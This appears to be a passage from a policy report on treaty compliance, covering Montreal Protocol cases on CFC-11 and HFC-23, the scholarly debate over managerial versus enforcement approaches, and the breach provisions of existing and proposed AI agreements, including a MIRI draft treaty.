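Emissions then fell quickly. Measurements at Gosan and Hateruma showed eastern China emitting 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes in 2019, somewhat less than before the increase. Worldwide emissions dropped by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their earlier level. But some of the illegally made CFC-11 is still in building insulation and will leak out over the coming decades.

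### Why nobody opened a case

The Protocol limits the production and consumption of CFCs, not their emission, so the Committee could not directly use an estimate that eastern China was emitting an extra 7,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year. Production was probably higher than emissions because foam traps much of the gas, but nobody could say by how much. The Committee assessed compliance using the production that China had reported.

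Under the treaty, each Party has to ensure that its production stays within its limit, so a government can be in breach because of illegal factories it did not know about. The evidence pointed to a breach of this duty, and a Party could have used it in a complaint.

No Party complained, and China did not submit its own case. The Secretariat can also raise a possible breach, but reported data showing no production would not have revealed one. The Committee does not compare national figures with atmospheric measurements, just as it did not question their accuracy in the 1990s. The lack of a case was partly a choice, because other governments probably saw little to gain from accusing China while it was closing plants.

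A formal case would also have given them little extra leverage, because the standard threat to cut off imports would not have worked against companies that could buy CFC-11 made in their own country.

The Parties dealt with CFC-11 as a general problem. At their meeting in Quito in November 2018, they asked their scientific and technical panels to investigate the emissions and their possible sources. They asked every Party, without singling out China, to make sure the phase-out was holding and to tell the Secretariat of anything that might explain the increase. A year later in Rome, they asked experts to identify gaps in the monitoring network. Neither decision found any country in breach or set a deadline for any country to explain itself.

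### HFC-23, a gas with a duty to destroy it

HFC-23 is a waste gas that forms when factories make HCFC-22. Countries are phasing out HCFC-22 as a refrigerant, but the treaty still allows its use as a raw material to make products such as Teflon, as an opinion article in the South China Morning Post explains. HFC-23 has 14,800 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide over a century and an atmospheric lifetime of 222 years, according to IISD, the institute that publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

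Factories can capture HFC-23 and burn it. China and India, which made three-quarters of the world's HCFC-22 in 2017, began programmes in 2015 to reduce their HFC-23 emissions. Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, calculated that these programmes should have cut worldwide emissions by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017, but measurements of the air showed that emissions had risen.

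Unlike the CFC rules, the Kigali Amendment deals with emissions directly. Since 2020 it has required Parties to destroy the HFC-23 from their plants "to the extent practicable", and Parties that make HCFCs or HFCs must report what they emit. But the amendment sets no percentage, so a government can argue about how much destruction was practicable, and the Committee still depends on each Party's own figure.

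The newest comparison is in the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), which the panel prepared for the Meeting of the Parties that November:

| HFC-23 | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Emissions reported by Parties for 2024 | 1,003 |
| Panel's estimate for other industrial sources and uses | 500–2,500 |
| Total from known sources, rounded | 1,500–3,500 |
| Breakdown of other gases in the air (not in the total) | under about 200 |
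| Emissions calculated from measurements of the air, 2024 | 14,000 ± 1,000 |

The difference is around 10,000 tonnes a year, which has the same warming effect as about 148 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Measurement uncertainties are far too small to explain it, and the panel found no known source or combination of sources that could. The panel wrote that "a question arises about the completeness of the data" that Parties report.

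Parties reported generating 23,809 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2024, and by their own account about 4 per cent escaped. If all the unreported emissions came from the same plants, about half would have escaped. They may instead have come from plants or processes that no party reports.

Of the 1,003 tonnes that Parties reported, China reported 938 from 23 plants, the United States 57 from ten plants, and India none. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel could not fully explain why average emissions per plant varied so much. Countries had also described their methods in too little detail for the panel to be confident that they were all measuring the same thing.

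*Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* reports that eastern China's HFC-23 emissions were also substantially above the reported figures for 2020–22. The region accounted for 40 per cent of the worldwide total, according to measurements described in The Daily Climate's *China’s chemical plants release dangerous greenhouse gas far above reported levels*.

Worldwide HFC-23 emissions have fallen from their peak of about 17,000 tonnes a year in 2018 and 2019, but were flat from 2022 to 2024. NRDC, an American environmental group, points out that they began to fall after researchers exposed the problem in 2020. The duty to destroy the gas also took effect that year, so either could have caused the fall.

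### An argument over naming eastern China

In November 2025 Canada, the European Union, Norway and Switzerland proposed another round of reports on HFC-23. Some delegates asked what repeating the exercise would achieve. One delegation wanted the expert panels to look specifically at the discrepancy "in Eastern China that began around 2015" (Sollberger, Chasek and colleagues, 2025, *Summary of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*). Others objected to naming a region, and the final text did not name one.

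The date in that proposal may matter because a United Nations carbon market, the Clean Development Mechanism, sold credits for destroying HFC-23 until 2015. The gap between reports and measurements widened at about the time this market ended. Some plants may have stopped running their incinerators once nobody paid them to, but the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel told delegates that any link would be speculative.

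In the end, the Parties invited HCFC-22 producers to explain voluntarily how they estimated their emissions, if they had not already done so. They also invited countries to examine their own emissions. Only China, the European Union, Peru and Russia sent further information, although 14 Parties reported production and emissions data.

A year later in Kigali, the Parties encouraged one another to share emissions estimates based on air measurements, along with any related analysis. Sharing is voluntary, and no country has to account for the missing 10,000 tonnes. The Parties also asked the Scientific Assessment Panel, which advises them on atmospheric science, for more work on the remaining inconsistencies, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

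Some governments do not accept that the treaty gives them a general duty on emissions. *An urgent need to reduce emissions* (2025), by the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), reports that in a separate debate that year about chemicals used as raw materials, India refused to support a request for emissions data because there was "no obligation on emissions". EIA replied that Article 9 of the Protocol requires countries to cooperate on research and information about ways of reducing emissions. This is a fair reading, but a duty to cooperate on research is much weaker than a limit on emissions.

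### Monitoring stations without hosts

Stations at remote sites can show that worldwide emissions have risen, but tracing emissions to a province requires stations downwind of it. Gosan and Hateruma happened to be downwind of eastern China. In 2025 advisers to the Parties had a list of ten possible locations for new stations elsewhere.

The Parties agreed that November to continue assessing these sites, with the "voluntary participation" of the countries concerned, and gave the Secretariat up to $100,000 for the work in 2026. They also asked the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee to consider the likely costs when planning funds for pilot projects. According to Sollberger and colleagues, delegates ran out of time on the last evening and deleted the decision's preamble to get it through.

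In Kigali in 2026, the parties discussed who would run the monitoring stations, pay for them, share the data and bear liability, but they did not settle the arrangements for host countries and adopted no decision. Money is one obstacle. *Summary of the 48th meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (Sollberger, Chasek and Laurens, 2026) reports that the Secretariat warned that its own trust fund would fall below its required reserve by 2031 on current trends. Governments may also hesitate to host a station that could record their own illegal emissions or those of a neighbour.

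### Licences, customs and illegal trade

EIA argues that the CFC-11 affair exposed "major gaps" in the Protocol's monitoring, reporting, verification and compliance. Before the November 2025 Meeting, delegates spent a day discussing licensing, data and illegal trade. The European Union then proposed a decision on licensing, but other governments wanted it to cover more, and delegates could not finish it in two short negotiating sessions.

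By August 2026 there were two competing texts, both printed in the Ozone Secretariat's *Draft decisions for consideration by the Thirty-Eighth Meeting of the Parties* (2026):

| | African countries' draft | Draft by Australia, Canada, the EU, Norway and Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The Secretariat would write a checklist and study the cost of free licensing software | The Secretariat would list core features; Parties would track trade through free trade zones |
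| Data | The Secretariat would study ways to track chemicals along the supply chain, including online sales | Parties would report where their imports came from and cross-check company reports with customs data, where feasible |
| Illegal trade | The Secretariat would write standard procedures for detection, seizures and sanctions | Parties would strengthen checks on imports and exports |
| Help | The Fund would assess training needs | The text reminds developing countries of help already available |

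The African draft mostly gave work to the Secretariat and the Fund, while the other draft gave more work to governments. The second draft's most useful proposal was for countries to report where their imports come from. Exporters are already supposed to report where their shipments go, but reporting the source of an import is voluntary, and many countries don't do it. If both sides reported, the Secretariat could compare their records. For example, if one country recorded 50 tonnes of exports to a neighbour that recorded only 20 tonnes of imports from it, the other 30 tonnes would need to be explained.

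The Parties did not agree on either draft, or even on extra tools for countries to use voluntarily, and will return to the subject in 2027. Better trade records would help against smuggling, but neither draft would have done much about CFC-11 that companies made and used within China, because it never crossed a border and so left no customs records to compare. Neither draft would have had the Committee compare national reports with measurements of the air.

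### Who gets the credit for the fall in CFC-11

The CFC-11 case can be read as a success for the treaty's wider system. Scientists found the emissions, campaigners went to the factories, other governments pressed for answers without making a formal accusation, and China closed illegal plants. Worldwide emissions fell back to about their old level within two years of the first paper. A formal case could easily have taken longer and made China more defensive. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* calls the quick detection "an important scientific success", but also treats the emissions as evidence that the Protocol was working less well than expected.

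The timing only partly supports this reading. Emissions of CFC-12 and carbon tetrachloride in eastern China fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017 and 2018. Some of the decline may therefore have come before the May 2018 paper and any diplomacy that followed it. Chinese inspections or a change in the price of substitutes could have contributed. Publicity and pressure probably still mattered, since they gave the authorities a strong reason to find the remaining producers and keep them closed.

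The opposing view is that the case showed the non-compliance procedure cannot deal with breaches that somebody wants to hide. The producers operated for several years while the official figures looked normal, and the Committee had no part in finding or stopping them. The measurements do not show whether Chinese officials knew. If they had known, the procedure would have been no better at finding out, because the Committee cannot investigate in a country without an invitation.

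HFC-23 makes this second view harder to dismiss. The discrepancy has been public since 2020, the scientific evidence is strong, and the treaty contains a duty to destroy the gas, yet about 10,000 tonnes a year remain unexplained. Closing illegal CFC-11 plants removed an embarrassment for the Chinese government at little cost to lawful companies. The HFC-23 may well come from lawful plants, in China and elsewhere, which would have to pay to destroy a gas that has few buyers. Publicity alone gives governments less reason to act against these plants than against illegal ones, and after six years no Party has asked the Committee to take up the matter.

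## The dispute over what made countries comply

The disagreement over who deserves credit for the fall in CFC-11 is part of an older debate about why countries comply with treaties. In the 1990s, one group of scholars argued that most breaches were practical problems that other treaty members should help the country in breach to solve. Their critics replied that such help worked only because governments had promised so little. Both groups used the ozone treaty as an example.

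### The managerial approach

*On Compliance* (1993), by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American lawyers with long government experience, is the best-known defence of the managerial approach. They assume that states generally tend to keep their treaties, but admit that nobody can prove this. Anyone counting how often states comply would have to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

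They defend the assumption as plausible and useful. Officials are short of time, so they follow an existing rule rather than keep reassessing whether it still serves their interests, and they also feel bound by law. Governments agree only to treaties that suit them reasonably well, after much bargaining at home. Before the talks on the Vienna Convention, for instance, the American position had to clear the departments of Commerce and Energy, the environment and space agencies, the budget office and several others.

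On this view, few breaches are deliberate, and most have other causes. One is ambiguity. The GATT prohibited import quotas, so American trade lawyers under President Nixon arranged for Japanese steelmakers to limit their own sales "voluntarily", and it is hard to say whether that broke the rule. Another is incapacity. Any government can stop its own nuclear tests, but to cut pollution it has to pass laws, train inspectors and change what thousands of private companies do. Chayes and Chayes note that four years after the Montreal Protocol was signed, only about half its members had fully reported their CFC consumption, and most of the rest were developing countries that could not do so without technical help. The last cause is time. An economy takes years to change, so at any given moment some of the countries in breach will be on their way to complying.

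Chayes and Chayes think a treaty can work without perfect compliance. Treaty members tolerate some breaches as long as the basic bargain survives, much as American police seem comfortable with drivers who average about ten miles an hour over the highway speed limit.

Chayes and Chayes (1995), in *The New Sovereignty*, reject sanctions as the main remedy. They write that treaties seldom authorize sanctions, that members seldom use the authority when they have it, and that sanctions are "likely to be ineffective when used". Sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them and usually need a great power to lead. As a result, countries use sanctions unevenly, mostly against weak states, which makes the sanctions look illegitimate. Their alternative is to have governments report, explain themselves and get help, under steady pressure to justify what they do.

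That pressure can come close to a penalty. In 1989 the members of the treaty on trade in endangered species banned the ivory trade. Japan, a major buyer, had the right to opt out but gave up the idea under strong pressure from the United States and European countries. Chayes and Chayes report open suggestions that Japan would otherwise have lost its chance to host the next conference. They present the case as a vigorous defence of a treaty, but it also involved a threat to deny Japan a benefit.

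### The objection about easy promises

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance is high and enforcement is rare, but deny that this shows enforcement is unnecessary.

They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75 per cent less than before, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may simply have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose what they sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect members to keep breaking.

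Chayes and Chayes saw the fit between treaties and states' interests as one reason to expect compliance. Downs and colleagues argue that this fit makes compliance rates a poor guide to whether states would comply with a more demanding treaty. They therefore want to control for a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

They show why depth matters with a model of two countries that each charge a 100 per cent tariff and consider a mutual cut. Each would gain from the deal, but would gain more by cheating while the other kept its word. The only penalty for cheating is that the other country stops cooperating for a time. A 5 per cent cut requires a threat to stop for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. With a discount factor of 0.95, meaning that a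 gain next period is worth 95 per cent of the same gain now, even a threat to end cooperation for ever can support a cut of at most about 37 per cent.

(An ozone treaty needs some other penalty, since resuming CFC production would harm everybody.)

Downs and colleagues cite as evidence fields where commitments deepened over time. When governments agreed much larger cuts in trade barriers in 1994, they also removed the losing side's power to block a ruling. As European integration deepened, member states gave the European Court of Justice more power to punish breaches. The arms treaties of the 1970s had no such enforcement, and Downs and colleagues consider them shallow. SALT II, the second treaty on strategic arms, would have let each side's stock of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

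The later arms treaties fit the theory less well. Around 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles and then to cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent, without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that these agreements may not have been as deep as they look, because the Soviet political system was disappearing and might have cut its weapons anyway. They may be right, but nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty, so one can nearly always defend the theory by deciding afterwards that a treaty was shallow.

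They also concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for compliance than dispute settlement and enforcement together. They favour enforcement partly because negotiators can write it into a treaty, whereas nobody knows how to make the price of a substitute chemical fall on demand.

### A simple model of the choice

One inequality can hold both theories. A state complies when

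C ≤ A + pF + R

where C is the cost of complying, less whatever the country itself gains from it. A is the aid it would lose by not complying, p is the chance that the others detect a breach and punish it, F is the size of the penalty, and R is the expected loss of reputation, at home and abroad.

In an invented example, with all figures in millions of dollars a year, a country receives no aid. If it breaches a treaty, it has a 10 per cent chance of paying a penalty of 50 and loses 6 in reputation. The aid, expected penalty and reputational loss add up to 0 + 5 + 6 = 11, so the country will comply with a shallow treaty that costs it 10 but cheat on a deep one that costs 100.

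To make the deep treaty hold, the other members can change several things:

| Aid | Chance of detection and punishment | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 940 |
| 0 | 50% | 188 |
| 60 | 10% | 340 |
| 60 | 50% | 68 |

Downs and colleagues are right that the shallow treaty's penalty of 50 is far too small for the deep treaty. But with good monitoring and some aid, a penalty of 68 is enough, and with aid of 89, a penalty of 50 would be enough. The managerial school recommends better reporting and aid, so on these numbers its methods greatly reduce the penalty needed but don't eliminate it.

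The inequality assumes that a government can comply if it wants to. Suppose compliance would cost two countries 40 each, and the penalty is again 50 with a 10 per cent chance of having to pay. One country has plenty of money but cares little about its reputation. The other depends on its neighbours' goodwill, so a breach would do damage worth 50 to its reputation, but it can raise only 15.

| | Unwilling country | Country short of money |
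|---|---|---|
| Money it can raise | 200 | 15 |
| Reasons to comply (A + pF + R) | 0 + 5 + 6 = 11 | 0 + 5 + 50 = 55 |
| At the start | Refuses | Wants to comply but cannot pay |
| If the penalty rises to 400 | Complies, since 40 + 6 = 46 | Still cannot pay |
| If it gets aid of 25 instead | Refuses, since 25 + 5 + 6 = 36 | Complies, since 15 + 25 = 40 |

A bigger penalty makes the unwilling country comply but not the poor one, and aid of 25 does the reverse. Much of the dispute is about which kind of country is more common. A committee that could tell them apart would know whether to use penalties or aid, but an unwilling government has an incentive to claim that it is poor.

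### How each side reads the ozone record

A managerialist can point out how rarely the Parties have punished anyone. They dealt with missing data, late plans and excess consumption through letters, invitations, plans with target dates, and money, and did not expressly suspend a member's trade until November 2025. By about 2000 the Multilateral Fund had approved programmes in 98 countries, which according to Victor accounted for 95 per cent of consumption in all countries eligible for its money. The Fund paid for the staff who counted the chemicals and for the equipment needed to do without them. The Committee then checked each year whether the figures were falling. Most of the procedure's work was of this kind, and a theory built on sanctions does little to explain it.

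Downs and colleagues class the Protocol as shallow. They quote the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that it "codified reductions in CFC emissions that polluters were voluntarily prepared to accomplish". They also quote the economist Scott Barrett, who wrote in an early paper that the treaty may have added little to what countries would have done separately. If so, its good compliance record is almost no evidence of whether countries would comply with harder agreements.

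This is more convincing for the 1987 text, which required industrialised countries to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s, than for the 1992 decision to end it by 1996. Victor doubts that the rich countries would have banned these chemicals so quickly without the Protocol. But he adds that new substitutes made the later steps cheaper than they had seemed, so a stricter deadline did not necessarily cost more.

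The depth of the treaty also differed greatly between countries. The cost C was small, and could even be negative, for a rich country whose companies already sold substitutes. It was large for Russia, which had CFC plants, old factories and no money to convert them. An average compliance rate therefore does not show how much more the same deadline required of some members than of others.

### Victor on Russia

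In his 2000 article, Victor gave three reasons why countries so often comply with environmental treaties with hardly any enforcement. The most common is that the treaties require little. Under the convention on wetlands, a country can comply by listing one site and making a minimal effort to protect it. In 1985, European governments promised to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent from the 1980 level, and several had already done so by the time they signed.

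Victor's second reason is that campaigners, newspapers and courts in rich democracies press governments to keep their promises. He thinks this largely explains why every advanced industrialised country met its CFC deadlines. In the model above, this domestic pressure is a large R that has little to do with other governments. His third reason is compensation and sanctions, which matter most for countries that lack such pressure.

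He then used the ozone treaty to test the two theories against each other. He found that discussion and persuasion got countries to report data only when reporting was easy. In harder cases the Committee needed to be able to withhold something, as when it threatened Mauritania's status and aid. Russia, the hardest case, resisted diplomatic pressure for its data. In Victor's view, it gave way only to the GEF's money and to unofficial Western threats of trade sanctions, both of which came from outside the Protocol's procedure. He concluded that a body with "only the managerial tools at its disposal" would not change behaviour "when compliance is highly inconvenient".

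The Russian record supports his claim about money better than his claim about threats. Production ended when donors paid the plants to close, but nobody can isolate the effect of the threats.

A managerialist could also object to how Victor classifies the Russian case. Chayes and Chayes include financial help among their own remedies, so the case is evidence against a procedure limited to discussion, but not against one that also offers money. Financial help makes compliance possible, and it counts as enforcement only if a country can lose it, because the loss is a kind of penalty. The GEF's money served both purposes, since it paid for new equipment and the GEF held back one instalment until Russia had answered the Committee's questions.

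Victor thought the evidence partly supported both sides. In his view, Chayes and Chayes were right that Russia had not planned its breach when the Soviet Union signed, and Downs and colleagues were right that strict measures were part of the solution. But he judged the record "too thin" to settle the debate by empirical tests.

### Barrett on the trade ban

Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, later viewed the ozone treaty more favourably than he had in the early paper that Downs and colleagues quote. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he argues that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance. A treaty that punishes only its own members gives governments a reason to stay out. The ozone treaty's ban on trade with non-Parties deals with participation.

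Such a ban grows stronger as more countries join. For example, a country's companies might earn 100 million dollars a year by exporting refrigerators that contain CFCs, and the country might save 20 million a year by staying outside the treaty. If members buy a tenth of its exports, the ban costs it 10 million and it stays out. Once members buy more than a fifth, it does better to join. Its own market then closes to the remaining outsiders, which gives the next country more reason to join. If enough countries join early, the rest follow, and members may rarely have to block a shipment.

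The threat also has to be believable. Many sanctions hurt the country that imposes them, which gives it a reason to back down. The ban on CFC trade was easier to carry out because it protected members' manufacturers from rivals who had avoided the cost of switching. Barrett warns that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty might lack credibility and legitimacy. The CFC trade ban covers a few chemicals and the products that contain them, whereas almost every traded good takes energy to make.

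*How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* (2024), an opinion article by Barrett and others, recommends separate agreements for narrow but important industries. It cites the ozone treaty and the convention on pollution from ships as models because both contain binding duties that countries can enforce through trade.

The trade ban explains well why countries joined, and probably why they stayed. Russia never tried to leave, although it had the right to. The ban explains less about how members behaved, because a Party that exceeded its limit kept its trade with the others. The Fund is a rival explanation of membership. Developing countries led by India refused to tighten the treaty in 1990 until the rich countries agreed to set up the Fund, and Victor believes few of them would have been members without it. Barrett also credits more than trade. The summary of Barrett (2009), in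 *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, attributes the treaty's success to "credible sanctions" combined with well-designed compliance and enforcement mechanisms.

### Why one treaty cannot separate the causes

When a country complies, an observer learns only that the right-hand side of the inequality was at least as large as the cost. A country that faced a cost of 10 and had reasons worth 11 looks the same as one that faced a cost of 100 and had reasons worth 120. Without knowing the cost, nobody can say whether the treaty had a small or large effect, let alone which part of it was responsible.

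To find out what made countries comply, one would compare similar countries that got aid without a threat, a threat without aid, and neither. The ozone treaty allows few such comparisons. The ban on imports from countries outside the treaty and the creation of the Fund both date from 1990, and both reached nearly every developing country. The OECD lists the Fund, the link between science and policy, the gradual tightening of controls and the compliance procedure as important innovations of the treaty, and also calls its trade restrictions novel. All of these operated together while substitutes were getting cheaper. Almost every state joined, so few were left outside for comparison. The GEF's evaluators had the same trouble finding a control group.

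Cases within the treaty help settle the dispute a little. Mauritania ignored letters for months but sent its data within days of a threat. Because the country and the duty were the same, this is a fairly clean comparison of letters and threats, though only for an easy task. North Korea lost its aid and stayed in breach, which fits the managerial view, but it was also unusually isolated. The fall in CFC-11 emissions fits neither theory well, because the makers were hiding from the authorities, beyond the reach of reporting and discussion, and no government proposed a penalty.

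Countries may also have complied for more than one reason. In a 1998 review of theories of compliance, the political scientist Beth Simmons noted that the theories overlap. For example, scholars who stress shared norms hardly deny that powerful states sometimes impose those norms by force.

### Evidence from other treaties

The rules against oil pollution by tankers come closest to a before-and-after test. From 1954 governments limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea. Compliance was hard to check, and Downs and colleagues report that discharges ran from three to over thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, to keep it from mixing with oil. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, but compliance became almost perfect.

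Chayes and Chayes use this case to show how an international organisation can raise compliance by finding a rule that is easier to monitor. An inspector can see a tank, but not a discharge at night in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues stress the penalty. Ports could now detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fine. The probability of detection (p) and the penalty (F) rose together, so the case doesn't show which mattered more. It does suggest that either change alone would have achieved much less.

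The political scientist Jonas Tallberg (2002), in *Paths to Compliance*, argued that the two approaches work best together. His main case was the European Union, which he compared with several other international systems. The European Commission, the Union's executive, begins by advising governments and discussing their problems. If that fails, it sends a formal letter, then a detailed legal opinion, and finally takes the country to the Court of Justice. Since 1993 the Court has been able to fine a country that ignores its judgment. It first did so in 2000, ordering Greece to pay 20,000 euros a day over an illegal waste dump in Crete.

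Governments settle most of these cases well before a judgment. Tallberg calls the arrangement a "management-enforcement ladder" and credits it with making most breaches temporary. The friendly early steps work partly because governments know that tougher ones can follow. The ozone procedure similarly moves from explanation to plan to caution to suspension, but its later steps are far weaker. Like the ozone record, Tallberg's evidence shows that a combination of measures can work, but not how much each one adds. The Union combines help, a court, large subsidies and a membership that few governments would give up.

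Comparing many treaties avoids relying on a single case. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Steven Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) gathered 224 studies of treaties' effects and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, security and other subjects mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature negotiators can choose that showed potential to make these other treaties more effective.

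This is the best statistical support for Downs and colleagues, but it has a selection problem of its own. Governments may accept enforcement mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, and those treaties would do well even without it. Trade agreements also have a built-in penalty in retaliatory tariffs. The review also provides some support for Chayes and Chayes, because where treaties did have effects, they seemed to come more from socialisation and shared norms than from slower legal processes.

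### Courts and committees

If enforcement matters, a court may do better than a committee of governments, but only when somebody brings a case. How often that happens depends mostly on the subject. Yang (2006), in *International Treaty Enforcement as a Public Good*, contrasts the World Trade Organization, whose members brought more than 250 disputes in about its first eight years, with the treaty on endangered species. Countries had broken that treaty in significant ways, but in thirty years no member had used its arbitration provision. The International Court of Justice, which can hear disputes on any subject, decided about one contested case a year during the Cold War, according to Simmons.

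Yang attributes the difference to countries' incentives to enforce. A country that takes another to court, or restricts its trade, bears the expense and ill feeling alone, while every member benefits if the offender returns to compliance. Each country therefore prefers to leave enforcement to others. In a trade dispute, the complaining country has its own reason to act because its exporters are losing money, but no country has a comparable private stake in another's CFC consumption.

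On this account, international law already has sanctions that could hurt, but too few governments are willing to use them. That is a problem for Downs and colleagues, because a penalty that nobody will impose adds nothing to pF, however large it is. It is less of a problem for Barrett's trade ban, because the treaty applies the ban to every non-member without a separate decision each time, and members benefit from carrying it out.

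Legal scholars who have recently compared courts with compliance committees tend to treat them as complements. A court rules authoritatively on what a treaty means, but usually in a dispute between two states, on the points they choose to argue, and after the damage is done. A committee can act early, without an injured state bringing a case, and can review the same country every year until the problem is solved. But it tends to depend on what governments report about themselves. When outside experts evaluated countries' readiness for epidemics under the World Health Organization's rules, the countries' own scores were about 20 per cent higher than the experts'.

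These comparisons cover legal powers and procedures, not results, so they cannot show whether a committee backed by a court would get more compliance than one without. Governments have meanwhile been moving towards committees with fewer powers. The compliance committee of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change has no sanctions, not even a vague list of possible penalties like the one the Parties to the ozone treaty adopted in 1992.

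## What AI agreements provide for breaches

Existing international agreements on AI rely on reports, consultation and publicity. Some treaties that researchers have proposed would go much further, and one would allow military strikes on data centres as a last resort.

### Agreements already in being

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention comes into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. Once it is in force, states that have ratified it must make sure that AI used by their public authorities, or by companies acting for them, respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address the risks from other companies' use of AI, but may choose how. National security is exempt.

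The convention's members report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can recommend how to interpret and apply the convention, and can help two members settle a dispute amicably. If they still disagree, they must settle it through negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention has no compliance committee and no list of measures for responding to breaches. It requires each member to have a national oversight body and to give people harmed by AI systems a remedy, so any enforcement happens mostly at the national level.

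The G7's Hiroshima Process applies only to companies that volunteer. The G7, a group of large rich democracies, agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. Since 2025 the OECD has run a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer a questionnaire about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers, which nobody audits. A company that gives a poor answer, or breaks the code after promising to follow it, risks only criticism.

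The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also binds companies, in so far as it binds anyone. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan built on independent audits and "robust internal controls". It had no dates at first, but the companies have since agreed some with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

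| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own staff team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is keeping the pledges |

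The pledges are voluntary, and the accord sets no date by which auditors must finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The accord states no consequence if an auditor finds a serious failure, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that it lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight.

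Other recent texts contain hardly any duties that a government could breach. In February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi supporting secure and trustworthy AI. It contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The G20 countries have since backed a non-binding framework that discourages governments from setting up new AI regulators.

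### A draft treaty with force at the end

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft of fifteen articles from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. MIRI believes that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks, would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with present methods. The draft aims to delay such systems until the world is confident of controlling them, as did an earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023).

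Its main duty is a limit on training, the process that creates an AI model. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform:

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception |

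The upper limit is below the amount of computation some developers were already using. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Further training of models that predate the treaty has a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP.

Members would also have to declare every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and open it to inspectors. Research that would make general AI systems much more capable, or much cheaper to train, would be restricted too. Members would look for breaches using these declarations and inspections, satellites, spying, interviews with researchers, and whistleblowers, who could claim asylum.

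If one member of the draft treaty suspects another of a breach, such as hiding a data centre, the suspected country has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with three months under the ozone procedure. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the first country can ask the treaty's Executive Council for a "challenge inspection". Once the Council approves, the suspected country must let the inspectors in within 24 hours, though it has a say in who they are. If the Council then finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".

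The Council would at first consist of the United States and China and would act by consensus. The draft does not bar a member from deciding its own case, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. However, each would run its own verification effort and receive everything the technical body collects.

A member would not need the Council's permission to take Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. The member must have credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits, and its response must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publicly state what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory.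 The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

In one definition, the draft presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is meant to create superintelligence. A company that exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP for a commercial purpose would therefore supply part of the legal case for an attack, although the attacker would still have to show that force was necessary.

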